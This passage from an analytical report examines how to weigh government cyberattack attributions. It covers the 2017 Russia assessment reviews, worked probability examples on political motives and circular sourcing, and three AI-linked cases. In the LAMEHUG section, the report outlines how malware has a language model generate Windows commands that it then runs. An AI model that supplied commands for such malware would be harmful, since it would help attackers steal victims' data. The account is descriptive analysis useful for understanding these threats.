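That claim depended mainly on the one CIA report that Brennan had restricted. The remaining support was the public behavior of Russian officials and state media, plus a sensible inference that hurting one candidate in a two-person race helps the other. The analysts had also left out some credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. They had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with the other agencies.

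The reviewers also criticized the use of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by a former British spy. The FBI's leaders had insisted on including it, although senior CIA managers objected that it failed basic standards. The agency heads put a summary of it in an annex, with a note that the analysts hadn't used it to reach their conclusions. But the main text of the secret version cited the annex to support the claim that Putin wanted to help Trump win.

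The version published in January 2017 didn't mention the dossier or that the claim depended mainly on one report. The NSA's moderate confidence was the clearest sign that the claim was weak, and that caution turned out to be justified.

Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee wrote a second review. They began drafting it in 2017, and the government declassified it on July 22, 2025, according to their *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025). They were harsher than the CIA reviewers, but they too found that the analysis had failed only on the claim about helping Trump. They considered 12 of the 15 sources behind that claim unremarkable and the other three flawed, according to emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine to Launder Donald* (2025), a blog post critical of the report.

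CBS News' *Gabbard releases more Russia documents, prompting concerns over intelligence sources* quotes a disputed sentence that came from a human source. According to the sentence, Putin decided to leak the DNC emails after he came to believe that Clinton had the better odds of winning. It also describes Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on", which could mean that Putin expected Trump to win or that he wanted him to. The first reading fits badly with Putin's belief that Clinton was ahead. But even if he wanted Trump to win, he might have leaked the emails mainly to weaken Clinton before she took office.

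A senior CIA officer said of the phrase that "five people read it five ways". The CIA reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and judged that the original analysts' reading fit it best. So the claim may well be true, even though it didn't deserve high confidence.

None of these reviews overturned the finding that Russia had hacked and leaked the emails. The reviews by House Republicans and Ratcliffe's CIA are particularly good evidence for that finding, because both would have benefited politically from exposing a larger error.

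### What a committee can miss

A legislative committee with access can compare an agency's claims with its raw reports, which no journalist or academic can do. House Intelligence Committee staff spent about 1,400 hours doing this for one intelligence assessment, mostly in a vault at CIA headquarters. But the committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) says they couldn't search the agencies' files for contrary evidence. They saw only the reports that the director of national intelligence said the assessment had cited, along with some other material. The FBI also refused to let about 30 important employees speak to them.

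An agency can therefore influence a review by deciding what the reviewers see, and it can also slow them down. The House staff complained that they had to work for months without computers, then on machines so unreliable that text moved around between sessions.

Politicians can also misuse a committee by writing a one-sided report whose sources outsiders cannot inspect. Agreement between parties reduces this risk, so the Senate's bipartisan report deserves more weight than one written by either party alone. Even then, committee members usually depend for information on agencies whose budgets they approve and whose work they may want to defend.

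### Selective declassification

Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released these reviews in July 2025. Outsiders could then see details that the agencies had kept secret for more than eight years, including the ambiguous sentence about Putin. Both officials also gave the public a misleading account of the reviews.

Ratcliffe wrote on X that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". He didn't mention that his own reviewers had supported the assessment's overall conclusion. The Japan Times notes that this support appeared near the bottom of the seventh page of their eight-page memo. Reuters' *CIA review finds flaws but does not dispute finding Putin sought to* (2025) reported both the review's criticisms and its support for the conclusion in the first paragraph. Because Ratcliffe had released the memo along with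 his summary of it, reporters could see what he had left out.

Gabbard went much further, and her office, ODNI, announced that the documents confirmed "a treasonous conspiracy" led by Obama. But weak support for one judgment doesn't show that anyone invented it, and CBS News concluded that the House report did not fundamentally change the earlier findings.

House Intelligence Committee Democrats also used the CIA review selectively. Their *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) cites the review as confirmation that the Steele dossier played no role in the assessment's conclusions, but the passage it quotes praises the assessment's general standards and doesn't mention the dossier. It leaves out the reviewers' complaint that citing the dossier had undermined the credibility of an important judgment.

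The releases may also have done the damage that secrecy is meant to prevent. The House report discussed a human source and NSA intercepts. Warner (2025) said in *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard’s Release of Partisan HPSCI* that the release endangered some of the country's most sensitive sources and methods. Warner, a Democrat, had a political reason to object, but the agencies had cited the same risk when they withheld evidence in 2017. A government that accepts this risk to attack a domestic opponent will find it harder to cite secrecy when it is next asked for proof against a foreign adversary.

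### When allies join an accusation

Allied governments can add evidence that the accuser doesn't have. In January 2018, Dutch journalists reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of Cozy Bear in 2014. Cozy Bear was one of two Russian hacking groups that later broke into the DNC. The Dutch reportedly watched the hackers through a security camera at the group's building and passed what they learned to the United States.

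If the journalists were right, the Dutch had their own access. But a Dutch statement supporting the American accusation would still not be fully independent, because the Americans may have relied partly on Dutch evidence. Treating the two governments as separate witnesses could mean counting the same evidence twice.

Secret evidence has been badly wrong before. Before the Iraq War, German intelligence passed on claims by an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American officials repeated the claims as established fact. Several governments seemed to have evidence of Iraqi biological weapons, but much of it came from Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied.

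Allies may also sign a statement out of loyalty, or because they want support for their own accusations later. The wording can show how much they endorse. In July 2021, the United States blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. The European Union said only that the hackers had operated from Chinese territory, which left open whether the Chinese state was responsible. A headline saying that the EU had joined the accusation would hide this difference.

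An ally's support is stronger evidence for a government's claim if the ally says it made its own assessment, describes attacks on its own networks, or has something to lose by accusing the country. Even then, the ally may have no separate evidence that the attackers used AI if the only record is in one company's logs.

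## How much should political motives lower confidence in a claim?

Outsiders who can't see secret evidence often ask what the accuser stands to gain. The question is useful, but a government with a strong reason to accuse a rival may still be right. A motive makes the accusation weaker evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much weaker.

### What an accusation is worth

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Sudland did or didn't attack Norland's tax office, and Norland's minister then accuses Sudland. The accusation should raise the reader's confidence that Sudland did it only if the minister is more likely to make the accusation when it is true. If Norland would accuse Sudland in 60 of 100 cases where Sudland was guilty and in 20 of 100 where it was innocent, the accusation is three times as likely when Sudland is guilty. The odds of guilt therefore rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and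 the reader's confidence rises from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose Norland wants an excuse for tariffs on Sudland's steel. It still accuses Sudland in 60 of the 100 guilty cases, but also in 40 of the 100 innocent ones, because officials have become less careful about the evidence. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader's belief rises only to 60%.

A political motive should lower confidence more if it led officials to accept weaker evidence than if it only made them keener to publish what they had. If the tariff dispute made Norland twice as likely to accuse Sudland both when Sudland was responsible and when it wasn't, the ratio between those probabilities wouldn't change, so the dispute would be no reason to trust the accusation less.

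Even if Norland blamed Sudland for every computer failure, the accusation would not be evidence either way, and the reader's confidence would stay at 50%. Norland's motive is therefore not evidence that Sudland is innocent.

Independent evidence can offset the doubt that a motive creates. Suppose a security firm with no interest in steel independently finds the attackers' server, and that this discovery is ten times as likely if Sudland is guilty as if it is innocent. The odds of guilt rise from 1.5:1 to 15:1, or about 94%. Without the motive, they would have risen to 30:1, or about 97%. The motive lowered the reader's confidence by 15 percentage points when the accusation was the only evidence, but lowers it by only about three after the discovery.

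A second source that only repeats the first adds almost no evidence, because it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Suppose ten governments, including Norland, accuse Sudland. A reader who starts at even odds and gives each accusation a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would become 98% confident. If the other nine relied only on Norland's accusation, the reader's confidence should be about 60%.

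These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often real governments accuse the wrong country. The results also depend on the starting estimate. A reader who began at 20%, perhaps because Sudland had never attacked anyone before, would reach only 27% after the motivated accusation and 79% after the security firm's discovery.

### Why a long accusation is less likely to be entirely true

Suppose the minister says that a unit of Sudland's army used AI to break into the tax office and couldn't have done so without AI. Because the minister named an army unit, the claim about the actor is also a claim that the state directed the break-in.

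| Claim | Chance, if the earlier claims are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke in | 95% | 95% |
| The army unit did it | 80% | 76% |
| The unit used AI | 90% | 68% |
| AI was decisive | 40% | 27% |

The minister's full statement is therefore probably false, although Sudland is probably guilty. Sudland's ambassador could correctly call the statement unlikely, and many listeners would conclude that Sudland hadn't attacked anyone. If the minister had instead blamed a private gang, and there were a 70% chance that Sudland directed it, the probability that the full statement is true would fall to 19%.

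Investigators can often raise the total most by working on the weakest claim. If they proved that the army unit broke in, the first two claims would be certain, but the total would rise only from 27% to 36%. Evidence that raised confidence in the last claim from 40% to 80% would double the total to 55%.

A political motive is usually a reason to doubt some of a government's claims more than others. A government that wants sanctions gains from naming a state, whether or not the hackers used AI. An agency that neglected its security gains from making the attackers sound unusually capable, so readers should be more skeptical of what it says about AI. A minister who wants to restrict open-weight models gains most from the claim that AI made the attackers more capable, and some AI developers would benefit from that claim too.

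### Reasons to accuse

Politics "may largely determine whether attributions are made public", according to *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020). *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint American and Chinese collection, lists motives for going public such as answering to voters, deterring further attacks, justifying a response and seeing how the accused state reacts. *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) describes the decision as a trade-off among many considerations.

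In *Strategic Publicity?* (2021), Heajune Lee collected the US government's public accusations against other states from 2010 to 2020 and found that they came through four separate channels rather than one policy process. An odd delay or a change of tone may therefore have more to do with which department handled the case than with a political plan.

States typically accuse their adversaries, according to interface, a think tank. Governments may handle a friendly state's hacking in private, so a count of public accusations is a poor guide to who hacks the most. But this selectiveness doesn't make any particular accusation false.

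Trade disputes are one documented motive for accusing an adversary of hacking. In March 2018, the US trade representative listed Chinese hacking of American companies among four grounds for new tariffs. But four years earlier, American prosecutors had charged Chinese officers with hacking steel and solar companies, so the tariffs can't explain where the evidence for those charges came from.

Officials may also blame an attack to excuse a badly built system, as in Australia's census crash. In May 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission's website for public comments failed after the comedian John Oliver urged viewers to use it, and the agency's chief information officer blamed deliberate attacks. In 2018, the agency's inspector general found that Oliver's viewers and the system's design were responsible.

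The same kind of excuse can be true, though. In September 2016, Yahoo said that a state-sponsored hacker had stolen data on at least 500 million accounts. Yahoo was trying to sell its main business to Verizon at the time, and losing data to a foreign government sounds less negligent than losing it to ordinary criminals. The security firm InfoArmor said that criminals had done it. In March 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB and two criminal hackers, who they said had worked together. If the charges are right, Yahoo and InfoArmor were each partly correct. Yahoo's motive was a good reason to have less confidence in its claim in 2016, but not to reject it.

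Accused states also cite their accusers' motives as a defense. In 2023, Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies blamed China for Volt Typhoon, a group that had broken into American infrastructure. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied in April 2024 that American agencies had promoted the story to get bigger budgets and keep their surveillance powers. Agencies do want bigger budgets, but that doesn't account for the technical evidence that they and Microsoft published. The Chinese center also had a motive, since it was defending its government.

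Politics can affect even the wording of a technical warning. Skinner reports that the FBI used the term "super intelligence" in its December warning because an executive order required it to, so readers can't infer from the term that the attackers had unusually powerful AI.

### Reasons to stay silent

Governments sometimes believe they know who attacked them and say nothing. In 2015, hackers stole records on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. That July, the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration had decided not to blame China publicly, partly because it didn't want to reveal its evidence.

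Australia may have had a commercial reason not to blame China publicly for a cyberattack. In September 2019, Reuters reported that Australian intelligence had found China responsible for hacking the national parliament and the three largest political parties. According to two of Reuters' anonymous sources, a secret report recommended keeping this finding quiet to protect trade with China. Trade interests can therefore lead a government to hide what it knows, though they might lead another to exaggerate.

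Embarrassment can also lead governments to understate the damage from an attack. Iranian officials first played down the effects of Stuxnet, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad did not acknowledge until November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems with some centrifuges.

Suppose Norland depends on Sudland's gas and would accuse Sudland of an attack in only 5 of 100 cases where Sudland is guilty and 1 of 100 where it is innocent. An outsider who is 50% confident that Sudland is guilty should become 83% confident if Norland accuses it, because Norland had good reason to keep quiet. If Norland says nothing, the outsider's confidence should fall only to 49%. Outsiders should therefore give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker, such as the House Republicans' acceptance that Russia had hacked the Democrats in 2016.

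The same test applies to denials. States nearly always deny an attack whether or not they carried it out, so a bare denial is almost worthless as evidence. A denial should carry more weight if it comes with evidence that others can check.

Private researchers can partly make up for official silence. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* points out that they are often faster and more detailed than governments, and sometimes name attackers that governments choose not to name. But governments then borrow from the researchers' work, which makes it harder to count the sources supporting a claim.

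### When several sources are really one

Circular corroboration occurs when a claim seems better supported because other people repeat it. The FBI's November 2026 alert about ARTEX shows how easily this can happen, even without a political motive.

In October, hackers broke into a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computer systems. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft said the group's AI agents had tried to sign in 2,900 times a minute and had managed to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, which are the separate Microsoft environments of individual customers. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, noted that Microsoft didn't say how many of those tenants the hackers had compromised.

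On November 13, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which is a stronger claim than attempted access. Four days later, gHale (2026) repeated the FBI's wording in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*. Todd made essentially the same claim in *FBI ARTEX Alert*.

By November 19, the sentence had changed. The copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers to "attempted sign-ins to" the 2,250 tenants. The FBI probably made the correction itself, because a local news site would have little reason to rewrite that one phrase.

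The number of tenants probably came from Microsoft alone, although someone who collected these reports on November 18 could have cited Microsoft, the FBI and two trade publications for it. The FBI gave the figure the same source number as its statement that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft had published that finding too, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026).

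Much of the alert relies on outside research in this way. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) attributes the count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels to the security firm Censys. The FBI did nothing wrong by using good private research, and it numbered its sources. It may have checked some of the findings against its own files, but it didn't describe such a check for the ConnectWise figure, so readers shouldn't treat the alert as independent confirmation of that figure.

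A shared mistake is a good sign of copying. Two people who had examined the ConnectWise attack separately would be unlikely to both wrongly report attempted sign-ins as access.

Other evidence about ARTEX is independent. CrowdStrike investigated attacks on South Korean financial companies, Amazon studied the theft of credentials for AI models, and Check Point examined databases from ten exposed ARTEX servers. These companies looked at different victims and machines, so their findings together are strong evidence that attackers use ARTEX. But evidence from the attacks in South Korea can't establish how many ConnectWise customers were affected or whether China was responsible.

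The FBI's December warning also adds something new, because the FBI based its advice on recognizing ARTEX on "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations". But some victims may have blamed ARTEX because they were looking for it after the November alert. Their traffic records would still be new evidence, though their use of the name might only repeat what they had read in that alert.

### Do officials risk their credibility?

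People who trust official accusations often reply that a government would damage its credibility by getting one wrong. If officials fear this enough, they should be careful even when they have a political motive, which would raise the ratio again.

False claims can damage a government's credibility for years. In early 2022, several European governments doubted accurate American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons. But most of the officials who were doubted in 2022 were not the ones who had been wrong in 2002, so officials who make an accusation may have less to fear from being wrong than their successors do.

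Officials who make mistakes aren't always punished. The head of Australia's statistics bureau, who had called the census crash a deliberate attack from overseas, stayed in his job until 2019. In the American case, prosecutors declined to bring charges after the inspector general asked them to consider whether officials had misled Congress. Accusations against foreign states carry even less legal risk. According to a chapter on international law in Levite and colleagues' collection, "no foreseeable punishment exists for irresponsible or erroneous allegations".

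Officials also have little to fear if nobody can discover the mistake. The FBI changed its wording about ConnectWise within six days, when anyone could compare it with Microsoft's. If the FBI had relied on a secret intercept, the error might have lasted for years. Fear of embarrassment is therefore a better reason to trust claims that others can check than claims that rest on secret evidence.

Even a strong fear of embarrassment has a limited effect on belief. If it raised the ratio for Norland's accusation from 1.5 to 2, belief would rise from 60% to 67%. If it completely canceled the motive's effect, belief would return to 75%. That is well below the 94% that a motivated accusation reached with one good piece of independent evidence.

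## How do three recent cyber accusations hold up?

Ukraine, China and the United States have each blamed a foreign rival for a recent cyberattack that supposedly involved AI. Ukraine's investigators published technical details of the malware. Chinese police named three suspects but released no code, and the American officials who blamed China would speak only anonymously. The same five questions apply to all three accusations, from whether the attack happened to whether AI made a difference.

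### Ukraine and LAMEHUG, July 2025

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government officials. The sender used a hijacked email account and posed as a ministry representative. The emails carried a compressed file containing a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG.

CERT-UA published its findings a week later. In outline, the program works like this:

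1. The victim opens the attachment, which starts LAMEHUG.
2. LAMEHUG sends a language model a written task, such as collecting information about the computer or copying documents into one folder.
3. The model replies with Windows commands.
4. LAMEHUG runs the commands without checking them.
5. It sends the results and the copied documents to a server that the attackers control.

LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. If CERT-UA is right about the culprit, the hackers were Russian, so the model's country of origin did not indicate theirs.

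Public evidence that malware uses AI is rarely better than it is for LAMEHUG. CERT-UA also published file fingerprints and server addresses, and several security firms analyzed samples and found the written tasks and the model's name in the code. SentinelOne counted 284 Hugging Face access keys, which presumably let LAMEHUG keep working if the platform blocked some of them. Because Qwen is open-weight, a skeptic can download it, enter the same tasks and see whether it returns working commands.

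But PromptLock also contained real prompts, and it turned out to be a university prototype. A sample of LAMEHUG can't show that anyone sent it to Ukrainian officials, and for almost four months the main public evidence that someone had was CERT-UA's own statement. In November 2025, Google reported that it had seen the same malware used against Ukraine in June. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, said it was the first it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

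If Google's date is right, Google found the malware before CERT-UA published anything, so it wasn't just repeating Ukraine's claim. But Google helps Ukraine defend its networks, and the two may have shared information privately. Google's report is good corroboration that the attack was real, though perhaps not fully independent.

CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in its attribution to APT28, and it didn't publish its reasons. APT28, also called Sofacy or Fancy Bear, is one of two Russian groups that broke into the Democratic National Committee, along with Cozy Bear. The malware contained few clues to who made it. It was a fairly simple program in Python, a very common programming language, and some of the servers it used belonged to legitimate organizations that the attackers had hacked. Google thinks the attackers probably stole the Hugging Face keys too, so the platform's records may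 lead to the keys' owners instead of the hackers.

Google also blamed APT28, without CERT-UA's qualification, but it didn't explain how it reached that conclusion either. So outsiders have no good reason to be more confident than CERT-UA was.

The link between APT28 and the Russian state is much better documented. Western governments identify the group with Unit 26165 of the GRU, and Mueller charged officers of that unit in 2018. If APT28 did send LAMEHUG, the Russian government was almost certainly responsible.

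It is doubtful that AI made a difference. LAMEHUG used the model to write commands that list running programs or copy documents. A competent programmer could write these in a few minutes, and hackers have built such commands into malware for decades. Leaving them out may have helped LAMEHUG evade security products that scan files for known commands. But the program then needed a connection to Hugging Face, so a network administrator could disable it by blocking one website. A ministry computer that suddenly contacts an AI platform may also attract attention.

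Google found newer versions of LAMEHUG that hid their code better, so the developers evidently thought the program was worth improving. But to show that AI helped, someone would have to test whether security products catch LAMEHUG less often than an ordinary program that does the same job. CERT-UA never claimed that AI was decisive, and it didn't report how many officials opened the attachment or what documents they lost.

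### China and the Asian Winter Games, April 2025

Harbin, in northeastern China, hosted the Asian Winter Games in February 2025. On April 15, the city's police offered a reward for information about three Americans they accused of carrying out cyberattacks on the Games for the NSA. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the attackers targeted systems holding athletes' personal data, as well as energy, transport and telecommunications networks in the surrounding province. Xinhua also reported that the University of California and Virginia Tech were involved, but did not say how.

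Earlier that month, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center reported more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems, over 60% of them from American internet addresses. Such a count can include everything from a serious break-in to an automated probe, and any well-known website receives many probes. The American addresses are also poor evidence against the NSA, because the police said the agency had hidden behind rented servers in Europe and Asia. If that is true, the traffic from American addresses may have come from someone else.

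The police named the three suspects and said they worked for the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit, but didn't explain how they had identified them. The police also said the NSA may have activated backdoors hidden in Microsoft Windows by sending encrypted data to certain computers, but they didn't release the data or a sample of a backdoor.

The claim about AI came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360 Security, not from the police. He told Chinese media that AI had clearly written some of the attack code. He may be right, since his company has investigated NSA hacking before and he may have seen code that outsiders haven't. But "clearly" may be too strong if he judged only by the code's style. Neither he nor the police published the code, so other researchers couldn't look for prompts in it, as they did with LAMEHUG, or even judge its style.

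Even if Zhou is right about the code, AI may have made little difference to the attack. A programmer might have used a chatbot to write a routine part of the program weeks earlier, and the attack itself could then have run without any AI. An AI agent that chose each step during the attack would be far more significant, but Zhou's statement about the code is consistent with either case.

Zhou also has interests of his own, since 360 Security sells protection against such attacks and the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2020. The police made their announcement during a trade war, days after the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%.

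Even so, the NSA can do what the police described. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe its Tailored Access Operations unit, and journalists used his documents in 2014 to report that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei. The Chinese accusation is therefore broadly believable. An agency that hacks Chinese companies might also want data on athletes and officials who visit China, but this doesn't show that the NSA took any.

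The US embassy in Beijing didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation. American intelligence agencies rarely discuss their operations, so outsiders can't infer much from the silence.

Russia's accusation over hacked iPhones lacked technical detail, which Kaspersky supplied in 2023. 360 Security could have done the same for the Harbin police's accusation. A file fingerprint, a piece of the code and a few timestamps would have given foreign researchers something to test, even if the police kept the rest secret.

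### The United States and ARTEX, November to December 2026

The American accusation developed over about three weeks, and different people made different parts of it:

- November 13: The FBI published its first alert on ARTEX, which it said "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used since at least August. Pavithran, in *US agency breaches raise alarm*, points out that the alert didn't connect ARTEX to the breaches at American agencies or blame China for them.
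- November 20: The Agriculture Department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline. The same day, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its National Crime Information Center, a database that police use nationwide. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) recounts both events.
- November 24: The New York Times reported a breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyze public and commercial information. The Times and Nextgov reported that the attackers had allegedly used ARTEX. It was not clear who was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026).
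- November 25: Microsoft named six groups that had used ARTEX, some of them working for the Chinese or North Korean state.
- November 30: CISA announced that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools, including some at federal civilian agencies. It named no victims and no country.
- December 4: Unnamed officials told the Times that hackers linked to China were most likely behind the breaches at all three agencies. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, accused unnamed people of using cybersecurity "to smear China".
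- December 5: The FBI published a second notice, which warned of "super intelligence" (AI) attacks on government and law enforcement but named no state.

#### How sure is it that the breaches happened?

The evidence is strongest for the breach of the system used by the CIA. The agency formally declined to comment, but according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), a CIA official acknowledged "a disruption to an unclassified network" to the Washington Examiner. A source gave Starks a similar account for *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026). Spy agencies have little reason to invent an embarrassing breach of their own systems, though they have a reason to play one down. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an adversary can learn from even an unclassified system which topics American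 analysts are following.

The Agriculture Department confirmed a disruption on the record, but that doesn't prove a breach, because a department can also take its applications offline to keep hackers out. The FBI has made no public statement about its crime database, so the claim that it was breached relies on unnamed sources.

In August 2026, the Justice Department had to correct an announcement about a Chinese hacking contractor because the announcement had confused targets with victims. The department clarified that the contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them.

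#### What ARTEX can and can't show

American investigators are probably well placed to know whether the attackers used ARTEX. The program does not conceal itself by default, according to Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), a news story about Microsoft's findings, and the agencies should have records of the traffic.

ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) pointed out that when the CIA breach became public, nobody had published how the attackers got in or any indicators of compromise. CISA's alert is useful because a named agency stands behind it, and it makes the use of ARTEX at some federal agency very likely. The Agriculture Department might be one of the victims CISA meant, but the alert doesn't establish that.

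Even unmistakable traces of ARTEX don't identify who used it, because its users are varied. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups. Microsoft considers Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon Chinese state hackers, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet North Korean ones. It considers a fifth group, Storm-0940, aligned with China and blamed it for the ConnectWise attack. The sixth, Storm-3358, attacks financial companies for money, as Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) had described earlier that month. The list includes only groups that Microsoft has noticed and chosen to name.

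A Chinese engineer, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as Li Puhua, developed ARTEX, and the attackers who use it mostly connect it to Chinese models. Li put it on GitHub, where anyone could download it, so the engineer's nationality is no better evidence of who attacked the CIA than Alibaba's was of who attacked Ukraine. A politician could still truthfully call ARTEX a Chinese hacking tool.

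#### The evidence against China

The officials who spoke to the Times cited the use of ARTEX, the choice of targets and other forensic details, according to YAC News. They didn't describe those other details, which may well be their strongest evidence.

The targeting of the CIA's system suggests a spy service, because a foreign government would want to know what American analysts are reading, while an ordinary criminal would struggle to profit from it. Farm payments are a more unusual target for spies, and criminals could have wanted either the payments or the police records.

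Targets are also a weaker clue when an AI agent does the searching. Human hackers have limited time, so the networks they choose show what they want. An operator with ARTEX can attack many organizations at once and keep access to whichever ones are badly defended. The FBI wrote in its first alert that the program is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals. The Times said it was unclear whether the activity went beyond opportunistic probing, according to the summary in IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026).

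Some of the evidence came from SpyCloud, a private security company in Texas, which studied a server the hackers appeared to be renting and found that its activity matched working hours in China. American prosecutors used the same kind of clue against Chinese officers in 2014. It does little to separate the suspects here, because the other ARTEX users Microsoft tracks include North Koreans, who are one hour ahead of China, and a criminal gang in Cambodia, which is one hour behind. AI agents can also run all night, so the pattern is stronger evidence if SpyCloud measured things people did, such as logging in to give the agents new targets, than if it measured the agents' own traffic.

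The strongest public reason to suspect China may be what Chinese hackers have done elsewhere. In October, CrowdStrike reported that a group connected to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries on several continents and American defense and semiconductor organizations. That looks like spying, and it shows that at least one group with ties to China was using the tool against governments shortly before the American breaches. But neither CrowdStrike's finding nor Microsoft's list shows that this group got into the CIA's system.

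Some of the evidence fits China less well. Officials and researchers told the Times that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese hackers. AI could explain the change, since it makes parallel attacks easier. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, who heads an American company that builds hacking tools for governments, as saying that users of such AI tools are "trading off on stealth". A spy service that wanted to stay in the CIA's system for years would probably have chosen a stealthier method. It might still accept a higher risk of detection if it expected to find what it wanted within hours.

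According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the CIA's system, but they and outside experts called it likely that such hackers had also breached the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Neither phrase is one of the three standard confidence levels. The headline that China hacked the CIA and the FBI leaves out this difference in confidence.

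The officials also did not say that the Chinese government ordered the attacks. "China-affiliated" could mean the Ministry of State Security, the army or one of the private contractors that work for both. It might also cover a contractor's employees who were hacking for their own purposes, as the Changsha students in Anthropic's September report may have been.

By December 5, many news outlets had published the accusation, but nearly all were summarizing the same Times article. The Times had spoken to several officials, which is better than one, but those officials may have read the same internal assessment. SpyCloud's research is separate from that assessment, though it also reached the public through the Times article.

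#### Why no agency has put its name to it

American agencies do sometimes accuse China openly. On October 8, 2026, the FBI and nine other agencies from seven countries published *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*. The 58-page report names a Chinese company that helped the hackers and comes with indicators of compromise that anyone can download. It concerns other attacks, but it shows what the government could publish about the ARTEX breaches.

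The agencies may need more time, because the breaches were only weeks old when the officials spoke to the Times. Politics may also have played a part. President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, and shortly before the summit he told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us." An administration that wanted a friendly meeting had a reason not to accuse China. The official silence is therefore only weak evidence that the agencies doubt the attribution.

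The anonymous officials may have had the opposite motive. Someone who wants a tougher China policy or more money for cyber defense could get it by talking to the Times. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee quickly used the story to demand that Trump rebuild CISA, which has lost many staff. Their case is reasonable whoever was responsible, because a North Korean group or a criminal gang could use the same weaknesses.

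The FBI's second notice is the closest thing to official evidence. Besides listing internet addresses, the FBI described scripts on the attackers' servers, including some for guessing passwords, so investigators had evidently seen more than the victims' traffic. If the Agriculture Department published the addresses used to attack its payment system, outsiders could compare them with the FBI's list. A match would connect the breach to the wider campaign but wouldn't show who ran the campaign. The FBI also warns that many of the addresses may since have passed to harmless users.

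The claim about AI's effect is also modest. Officials told the Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and that hackers use it to speed up work they were already doing. The two accounts are consistent, and the claim about speed is plausible. To check it, outsiders would need to know when each intrusion began, how long it took and how many people were involved. The agencies have published none of this, and as of December 6 it was still unclear how serious the breaches were.

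### The three accusations compared

In the table below, a claim is "confirmed" if outsiders can check the main evidence themselves or a second investigator observed the same thing. It is "supported" if public evidence favors it but real doubt remains, and "asserted" if it has little or no published evidence. "Unknown" means the public record gives no basis for an answer.

| Claim | Ukraine: LAMEHUG | China: Asian Winter Games | United States: agency breaches |
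|---|---|---|---|
| The attack happened | Confirmed by Google's own observation, but the losses are unknown | Asserted, with attack counts that nobody outside can check | Supported for the CIA's system and the Agriculture Department, asserted for the FBI's database |
| The named actor did it | Supported: CERT-UA and Google both blame APT28 but give few reasons | Asserted: police named three people without showing how they identified them | Asserted by unnamed officials, with weak support from SpyCloud's research |
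| A state directed it | Supported, if APT28 was responsible | Asserted | Unknown: officials said only that the hackers had ties to China |
| The attackers used AI | Confirmed: the prompts are in the malware | Asserted by the founder of 360 Security, not by the police | Supported in general by CISA's alert, asserted for each of the three agencies |
| AI made a difference | Unknown, and doubtful because the commands were so simple | Unknown | Asserted: officials say AI made the attacks faster |

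## Which claims about AI propaganda have been checked?

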